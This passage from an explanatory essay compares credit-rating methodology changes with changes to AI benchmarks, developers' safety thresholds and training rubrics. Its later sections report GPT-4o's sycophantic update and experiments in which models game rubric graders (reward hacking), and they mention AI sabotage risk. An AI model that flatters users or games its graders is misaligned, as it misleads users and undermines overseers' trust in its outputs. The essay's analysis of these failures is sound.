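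S&P itself reported the matter to the SEC and paid $1 million. In January 2015 it agreed to pay the SEC a total of more than $58 million over the three cases, and another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. The SEC (2015) said these were its first enforcement actions against a major rating firm. Most of the money was for the 2011 ratings, for which JD Supra, a legal news site, lists a $35 million penalty and $6.2 million in repaid earnings. S&P had earned about $7 million in fees from the six deals that went ahead. It also had to stay out of the main part of the CMBS market for a year, a penalty aimed at the market share that the SEC believed it had been trying to gain.

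### Morningstar's adjustments

Morningstar's case came closer to testing the new rules, because the conduct took place in 2015 and 2016. Its CMBS model reduced each property's income and value to simulate a bad economy. The SEC (2021) alleged that in 30 deals worth $30 billion, Morningstar let analysts adjust these reductions loan by loan without telling investors that the methodology allowed it. The analysts often made the reductions smaller, which lowered the credit enhancement required for many tranches and in some cases let issuers pay investors less interest.

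An analyst may have good reasons to treat one loan differently. A shopping centre with a bankrupt anchor tenant is riskier than its past income suggests, and an office let to the government for 20 years is safer. But if investors don't know that analysts can make such adjustments, they can't ask how often analysts do so or whether the adjustments usually favour the issuer. The SEC also said Morningstar had no effective controls over the adjustments.

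According to the business magazine CFO, Morningstar replied that it had followed the rules and that the SEC was overstepping its powers by trying to regulate the substance of methodologies. US law does forbid the SEC from doing that. If the SEC had told analysts not to adjust the stresses, or to adjust them by less, Morningstar would have had a strong case. But the complaint was narrower, and Morningstar could have kept every adjustment if it had described and controlled the practice.

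In January 2022 Judge Ronnie Abrams let most of the case go ahead. Insurance Journal reported that she found it plausible that Morningstar had failed to give users a general understanding of its methodology, and that its internal controls were ineffective. She dismissed the claim that the company had failed to identify the version used for each rating. The duty to name the version may therefore be less useful than it looks, because it doesn't help investors when analysts change assumptions from deal to deal within a single version.

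Morningstar agreed to a $1.15 million judgment in June 2022 without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2022), so no court decided whether they were true. The agency had retired the methodology in 2018 and closed in November 2020, three months before the SEC sued, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Sues Morningstar's Former Credit Ratings Agency* (2021). A penalty equal to less than 0.004% of the value of the securities involved, imposed on a closed business six years after the conduct, is unlikely to deter anyone. Morningstar also paid $3.5 million in 2020 to settle charges that it had mixed ratings work with sales, and that case probably mattered more to the firm.

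### Corporate ratings after Dodd-Frank

Enforcement cases cover only the agencies that got caught. To find out whether ratings in general improved, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law passed in July 2010. It found that after the law passed, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. It found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate.

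Their explanation is that Dodd-Frank made agencies more afraid of lawsuits and regulators. Rating a bond too high may bring trouble from both, while rating it too low mostly annoys the issuer, so agencies lean towards low ratings. Investors then learn to pay less attention to downgrades. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and S&P and Moody's had more reputation to protect.

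The finding about false warnings is weaker than it sounds. The CFA Institute's *Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings (Digest Summary)* (2015) defines a false warning as a speculative-grade rating on a bond that does not default within a year. Most speculative-grade bonds don't default in any given year, even when they are rated correctly. A rise in false warnings therefore partly restates the fact that ratings fell.

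The drop in the value of downgrades is more worrying, but fear of liability may not be the only cause. Dodd-Frank also ended an exemption that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies without publishing it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017) summarises research showing that companies then shared less of their bad news with agencies in private, and that downgrades came later. Late downgrades are usually less informative because investors have already heard the news elsewhere. The liability and disclosure changes both came in 2010, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

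Timing is the bigger problem for judging the methodology rules. The data in Dimitrov et al. run only to May 2012, and Rule 17g-8, which requires agencies to publish and explain material changes, did not take effect until June 2015. The results are therefore evidence about the threat of liability, and provide almost no evidence on whether it helps to publish a change, have a board approve it or apply it to old ratings.

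Two other studies found effects from different parts of the reform. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) compared low-rated firms with similar unrated firms and found that the rated ones cut their borrowing and investment after the law passed. This is a better design than a simple before-and-after comparison because the unrated firms went through the same economy, but it measures how borrowers behaved, not whether their ratings were right.

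*The Game Changer* studied companies near the line between investment grade and junk that bought a third rating, typically from Fitch. After Dodd-Frank, fewer companies did so, and a third rating had much less effect on their borrowing costs when S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether they were investment grade. The most likely reason is that regulators had begun to remove ratings from their rules, so companies had less to gain from finding another agency that would rate them investment grade. If so, removing ratings from rules is one of the few reforms with a measurable effect on ratings shopping, and it worked by making an investment-grade rating less valuable, without changing how agencies produced ratings.

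### Where practice did improve

The clearest improvement is in how agencies handle existing ratings when their criteria change. When S&P tightened its CMBS criteria in June 2009, it published an estimate of how far existing ratings might move and identified 3,563 affected tranches in 217 deals. Asset Securitization Report's *S&P Refines Criteria for Rating Conduit/Fusion CMBS* reports that 1,979 of these were already on CreditWatch Negative, the public warning of a possible downgrade, and that S&P added the rest on 26 June, the day it published the criteria. Investors could see immediately which of their securities might be downgraded. By 2012 S&P had a firm policy of reviewing every affected rating within six months.

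But the SEC's rule on applying methodology changes to current ratings can't have caused this, because S&P was already applying them years before the rule took effect. The six-month limit is the same as the EU's, so European law may have had some influence. S&P had also hired new managers after the crisis, partly to repair its reputation, and after 2007 any agency would have found it hard to defend not applying new methods to old ratings.

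The rules seem to have done little about the incentives behind the old problems. S&P, Moody's and Fitch issued 95.1% of outstanding bond ratings in 2019, according to Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, and their share was still about as high at the end of 2023. Congress wanted the SEC to set up a system for assigning agencies to structured products, so that issuers could no longer choose the most lenient one, but the SEC never did. Bush, a legal scholar, considers the American reforms partially successful and the European ones stronger, partly because the EU makes issuers of some structured products change agencies periodically and requires two ratings on such products. This judgement is about the design of the laws, and it could be right even if European ratings are no more accurate.

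The effect of the rules is hard to measure because there are hardly any similar agencies that did not face them. Dodd-Frank applied to every registered agency in the United States at once. The same three firms dominate in Europe, and a policy that a firm writes for one regulator can easily become its policy everywhere. Mortgage lending also became much more cautious after 2008, so a AAA security from 2013 might have outperformed one from 2006 even if the agencies' methodologies had not improved.

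No one knows how many undisclosed changes went unnoticed. Outsiders learned about S&P's averages because a few investors thought 14.5% looked low, and they learned about the surveillance workaround because S&P reported itself. If an agency had lowered its requirements by one percentage point without disclosing it, outsiders might never have found out.

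## How do AI benchmarks and risk thresholds change, and who decides?

The organisation that runs an AI benchmark can usually change it without asking anyone. Changing a capability threshold takes more steps, but developers still write the thresholds that apply to their own models. Some laws now require developers to disclose changes to their safety frameworks, but let them choose the thresholds.

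### How an edit moves the scores

A hypothetical benchmark has 60 coding tasks and 40 science tasks. Model A solves 48 coding tasks and 20 science tasks, and Model B solves 36 coding tasks and 30 science tasks. The maintainers then make one of four changes.

| Change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 66% |
| Remove 10 flawed coding tasks that neither model solved | 75.6% | 73.3% |
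| Use a stricter grader, which rejects 10 of A's answers and 2 of B's | 58% | 64% |
| Double the time limit, so that B, which is slower, finishes 8 more tasks | 68% | 74% |
| Give coding and science equal weight | 65% | 67.5% |

Any of these changes could be a real improvement. Perhaps a weak grader was accepting bad answers from A, or users care as much about science as about coding. But the stricter grader, the longer time limit and the new weights each put B ahead, so maintainers who have already seen the scores could choose the winner. The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five tries about 83% of the time.

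Replacing tests in a composite index can change its scores substantially. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, revised its Intelligence Index by dropping three tests that top models had nearly mastered and adding harder ones. The best score fell from 73 to about 50, although the models were the same.

### Time horizons and coding tests

METR revised its time horizon, also in January 2026, mostly by adding long tasks. The old version had only 14 tasks that took a human expert eight hours or more, too few to measure the strongest models well, and the new one has 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon still doubled every 196 days over the long run when METR used the old scores for the oldest models. But for models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

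Forecasters noticed the revision. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about it, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and said this suggested artificial general intelligence within about three years. METR has no model to sell, so the revision looks like a plain improvement in measurement. Because METR studies AI risk, it might prefer an alarming answer, but it published its data and code, so anyone who suspects bias can check.

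SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in open-source software, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

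That is about 82 broken tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that programmed flawlessly might score only about 84% unless it had seen the expected answers. OpenAI also found that some of the tasks had leaked into models' training data, so the last few points of improvement may have come mostly from memorization.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it was withdrawing a test on which a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, led with 80.9%. It recommended that everyone switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a check of 100 randomly chosen tasks from that benchmark, in which the most common fault was tests so lenient that they barely checked the required functions. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro itself and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

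I don't read much self-interest into this, because the evidence against SWE-bench Verified was strong and OpenAI later published evidence against the benchmark it had recommended.

 The flaws also matter beyond marketing, since OpenAI says it uses such measurements in deciding which safeguards a model needs.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical method turns millions of votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

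This is a form of ratings shopping in which the developer chooses among its own models instead of among rating agencies. If 27 versions are equally good and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. In their experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a similar test. They counted 205 models that had stopped appearing in the Arena without an announcement, compared with 47 officially listed as retired.

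LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. It said that any developer could test privately, and that it published a score only for the model the developer released, not the highest score from the private tests. This is a good answer to part of the criticism, because a lucky score should fade as new votes arrive. But it doesn't address the advantage a developer gains by learning what voters like from testing 27 versions instead of one.

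The Llama 4 release also showed that the phrase "the model they release" could be unclear. Meta advertised second place for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it, and LMArena tightened its policy. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit private versions and publish every result. LMArena objected that publishing scores for models nobody can use makes no sense. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but Skreta and Veldkamp's model supports a similar remedy for credit ratings, which is to disclose how many agencies an issuer tried.

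### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched each level of model ability to a required set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic loosened several of its testing rules in October 2024. According to its policy page, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). Its tests in one area had not been designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the old policy mentioned, and the new policy dropped the number because nobody could estimate such a margin with confidence. Anthropic also turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which prompted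 more testing but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically.

Each explanation is plausible. But in the first two cases Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it, and a reader can't easily tell whether the rule was bad or just inconvenient. S&P's analysts were in a similar position when they used lower loss severities before anyone had approved them, and they were probably right about the numbers.

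The timing of a change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Eight days before activating ASL-3 for the first time, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question. That may be true, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

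### Version 3.0

The biggest revision to Anthropic's policy came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language and the implied promise to pause. It separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model became a recommendation. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

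Anthropic also changed its list of risks, adding sabotage by AI systems and splitting chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without explaining why in the policy.

In return, Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models and gives its reasons for continuing. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of old goals, so outsiders can at least compare what the company promised with what it later declares it has achieved. One goal was to find weaknesses in its safeguards better than the participants in its bug bounty could, and Anthropic declared it met in October, almost three months early.

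Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Governments had been slow to act, and the research organisation RAND had said that some of the security Anthropic might need was not currently possible. The thresholds had also proved vague. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

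GovAI mentions another reason. When crossing a threshold may force a company to pause, the company has a strong incentive to find that it hasn't crossed. A downgrade below BBB- was costly for bond issuers in a similar way, because some investors could not hold junk bonds. A milder consequence may therefore produce a more honest assessment, although it also makes the assessment matter less.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, even though it had always been able to revise the policy. GovAI's reviewers worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies would use it as an excuse, and that Anthropic would still be assessing its own work. They still came to see the change fairly positively, because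 they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow.

The timing weakens that defence somewhat. On 10 February, Anthropic hesitantly concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so it probably wasn't a reaction to one model, and Anthropic published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 anyway. But outsiders had to take the company's word for the motive, as investors did with S&P.

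### One threshold, several definitions

The threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D) has changed more than any other.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Upper level: AI that dramatically speeds up progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
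| 3.1, April 2026 | As before, but "progress" explicitly means overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress, plausibly because of AI, that seems likely to accelerate further |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains doubling the rate of progress with an example. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, models gain the equivalent of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two years of such progress in one year would be equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

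The April clarification raised the threshold for anyone who had taken "doubling" to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra thinks the figure has since risen to perhaps ten, because easy discoveries run out faster.

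The July edit narrowed the threshold in another way. If AI tools made research much faster but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, leaving the overall pace constant, this would not count. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The edit took effect a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August Risk Report. It doesn't seem to have determined the report's conclusion, since Anthropic's stated reason for not declaring the threshold crossed was that the speed-up was less than twofold.

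According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report conceded that the speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Readers of the public report could not judge for themselves, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

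In an amendment to its share prospectus on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Using forecasts is sensible because by the time a benchmark shows an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished. But forecasts are harder to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind.

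Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to security research, much closer monitoring of its own AI development, and more testing, but not to a pause. Later that month, its chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). So the company slowed down without the old commitment, and chose the length of the delay itself.

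Not every redefinition made a threshold harder to cross. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel biological weapons covered significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May it has been broader in one respect, covering weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and narrower in another, because the model must be able to stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, a blogger who follows the company closely, worries about the narrowing. He also expects that any developer will change a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

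### Who approves a change

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed. Unlike a rating agency in the EU, it does not have to give advance notice or invite comments.

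The log is useful but unevenly detailed. By May 2026 Anthropic had published redlines, which mark every edit, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which included the two largest rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly all the text as changed, so a table of old and new commitments would have helped more. GovAI's reviewers had to compile one themselves.

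Outside review has had some effect on the Risk Reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the August report disclosed that lapse and changed February's "very low" risk rating to "low". In publishing its own lapse and raising its own risk rating, Anthropic compares well with Moody's, which hid its CPDO error for more than a year.

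### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It reduced the number of risk levels from four to two, High and Critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and left that risk to be handled by its usage rules and Model Spec. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research and made AI self-improvement a tracked category. An internal safety group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides whether to adopt them.

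OpenAI published a list of changes to its framework, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that it left one out. The old framework had called for tests of fine-tuned versions of a model, and the new one largely didn't. Because a company's own list can be incomplete, reviewers still need to compare the two texts.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels and a section on models that might deceive their operators, and dropped a separate threshold for autonomy. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Both decisions may be defensible, but a model that is very good at changing people's minds could now trigger safeguards at one company and not the other.

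### Safeguards that depend on competitors

All three companies have written their competitors into their frameworks.

| Framework | How competitors affect safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It will delay models if it clearly leads, or if all relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk and it can't yet match them | Strong or clear evidence about competitors |
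| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may reduce its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protections | None in the clause itself |

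Anthropic's clause originally allowed it to loosen its restrictions in certain cases, and now commits it to tightening them in certain cases. In 2023 it could loosen them only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Since version 3.0 it has started with the looser restrictions and promised to tighten them if it has a clear lead or its competitors do the same. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost.

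Rating agencies could have made the same argument. When Eric Kolchinsky at Moody's refused to rate a banker's CDO, the banker got his AAA ratings anyway. The AI companies have at least published their clauses in advance, and OpenAI's requires the company to announce when it uses the exception. S&P never told investors that it was adjusting its ratings to match Moody's.

When a company wants to relax a safeguard, the weak point is the evidence, because the company has to judge from outside how careful its competitors are while it has a product waiting for release. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its conditions applies.

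## How do the criteria used to train AI change?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a behaviour specification whose wording outsiders can debate, as they do with capability thresholds. But a developer can change what a model learns without changing the specification, by editing a rubric, replacing a grader or giving one part of the reward more weight. In April 2025, such a change led ChatGPT to flatter its users, although OpenAI's specification discouraged flattery before, during and after the episode.

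### From a written rule to a trained model

A rule such as "don't flatter people" can't train a model by itself. Someone has to turn it into a rubric, a list of things to check in an answer, each worth some points. A grader scores the answer on each item, and a formula combines the scores into the reward, the single number that training uses.

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

reward = sum of (weight × score)

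*Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, also divides by the total weight, so that adding items doesn't inflate the reward. If the weights already add up to 1, the division makes no difference.

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A blunt answer points out the flaw and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.95 for user approval.

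| Weights | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.8, approval 0.2 | 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 | 0.48 + 0.19 = 0.67 |
| Accuracy 0.4, approval 0.6 | 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66 | 0.24 + 0.57 = 0.81 |

The two answers tie when accuracy has a weight of 0.6. Near that point, a very small edit can reverse what the model learns from the question. Many training methods sample several answers and compare each reward with the group's average. If the method also divides by the spread of the rewards, as the widely used GRPO does, then with two answers a gap in reward of 0.01 pushes the model as hard as a gap of 0.15. Answers to other questions tie at other weights, so the model's overall behaviour usually shifts more gradually.

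This can happen without anyone changing the accuracy weight. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval has 0.2, and someone adds another measure of approval with a weight of 1, the weights total 2. Accuracy's share is then 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4, and approval's is 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6. The flattering answer now scores higher, but anyone who checks only the accuracy weight will see no change.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

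Something like this dilution seems to have happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's fuller account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where "sycophancy" means telling users what they want to hear, including when they are angry or about to do something rash. The update combined several changes that had looked good separately, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

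A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the evaluation and A/B test results, despite these testers' misgivings.

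OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the problem was obvious. That night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account by OpenAI, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. It also reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

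OpenAI was unusually frank in these accounts, but it wrote them within days and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It gave no reward weights and reported no experiment retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The signal is a plausible cause of the flattery, but how much it contributed is uncertain.

The closest case in the rating industry is Moody's unpublished Aaa standard. Moody's committee knew that this standard differed from the published one, whereas OpenAI apparently didn't realise that its reward no longer matched its specification. In both cases, the published text no longer described what users were getting.

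OpenAI then changed its review process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. In June 2025, OpenAI announced another reversal in its *Model Release Notes*. It was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, less than a week old and meant to improve the length of answers, because automated monitoring had found more content flags. Testing before release had evidently missed that side effect too.

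### Two published specifications

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and later put the text in the public domain. It keeps an open-source changelog and posts dated summaries of the larger updates. In September 2025 it created a top level of rules, called Root, that no user, developer or system message can override. In October it added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant, and in December, principles for users under 18. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises and removed advice that only older models had needed.

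Readers can therefore see what changed in the text, and usually why, but it is harder to tell when ChatGPT's behaviour will change. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. The dated summaries don't specify which models OpenAI has already trained on the new text.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose an edit to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from research, safety, legal and other departments approves the final version. The public can also comment. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but some of the results led to edits.

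When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec will sometimes be right, because a rule that seemed sensible when written may work badly in conversation. But it's also an easy way to make a model compliant, and it raises the same suspicion as relaxing a testing deadline just after missing it.

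In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles for Claude with a long constitution that explains the reasons for them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue that training on even a narrow rule can have broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the user, it might generalise from the rule and care more about covering itself than about helping. They offer this as their present understanding. If they are right, a one-line edit could change behaviour on subjects outside its own, and reviewers who read only the edited passage would miss the effect.

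An edit to the constitution can change both the examples that a model learns from and the rankings of its answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write practice conversations, produce answers that fit its values and rank possible responses, all of which can help to train later versions of Claude.

Anthropic promised to keep an up-to-date version of Claude's constitution on its website, but the promise doesn't cover a record of edits. The company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback before publication, and said it would probably do so again. Readers gave more feedback after publication. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes one who, while still on a first reading, reported an error in the rule against denying being an AI.

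Not everyone found the document easy to comment on. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany replies that if the company thought the text was unsuitable for the general public, it should have written a version for them. OpenAI, by contrast, says it wrote its Model Spec mainly for people.

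The layers beneath both documents are mostly private. Neither company's announcement includes its training rubrics, reward weights or instructions to graders. OpenAI says it leaves the exact training recipe out of the Spec because the recipe may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. That is a reasonable way to write a specification, but in April 2025 the model's actual behaviour got worse after the recipe changed, even though the desired behaviour had not.

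*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, based on a discussion among about 15 people working on AI safety, recommends that Anthropic be more open about how it trains Claude's character. Anthropic has said it aims to release more material on training and evaluation.

### Experiments on rubrics and graders

Because developers keep most of this private, the best public evidence on the effects of an edit comes from experiments on small open models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the wording of every criterion fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions, with three runs for each method. An AI judge then scored the answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria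 that physicians had written and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer made an urgent referral clear.

| How the criteria became a reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria, each counting only if all of it holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

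The model trained on the weighted sum scored higher on the rubric but much lower on the physicians' criteria. In that sum, a correct decision to send someone to hospital can earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, and the reminder is easier to produce. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

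The other weights didn't help, but this doesn't show that weights are unimportant. The researchers tried only one alternative set, and a sum with any positive weights still lets easy items make up for a missed important one. Grouping the criteria didn't solve the problem either, since no version trained with these rubrics got back to 54.1. In creative and other writing, a weighted sum improved the equivalent measure by 16 points, so the medical result may not carry over to other subjects.

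The researchers could see the bad incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers and recalculating the reward. Naming one more medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Checking an edited rubric this way takes far less computation than training a model on it. The check would have to come early to be useful, because in a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

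Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rubrics fixed and changed the grader. They trained the same model with a weak grader and with a strong one, and had a panel of three more capable AI models check the results. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and the strong grader on 92%.

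During training, the share of newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A typical mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Training makes whatever the grader rewards more common, including answers it rewards by mistake, so a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy once a model has adapted to it.

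Larger models showed the same pattern, but the team could afford only one training run per setup, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The strong grader also cost much more to run. A developer that switches to a cheaper grader may think of it as an engineering decision, but it is also a change to the criteria.

Training with a better grader did not make up for a flawed rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical prompts, but judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised them for being wrong or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the missing penalties caused this, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum used to combine scores. Both explanations could be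 right, because changing how the scores were combined recovered less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness.

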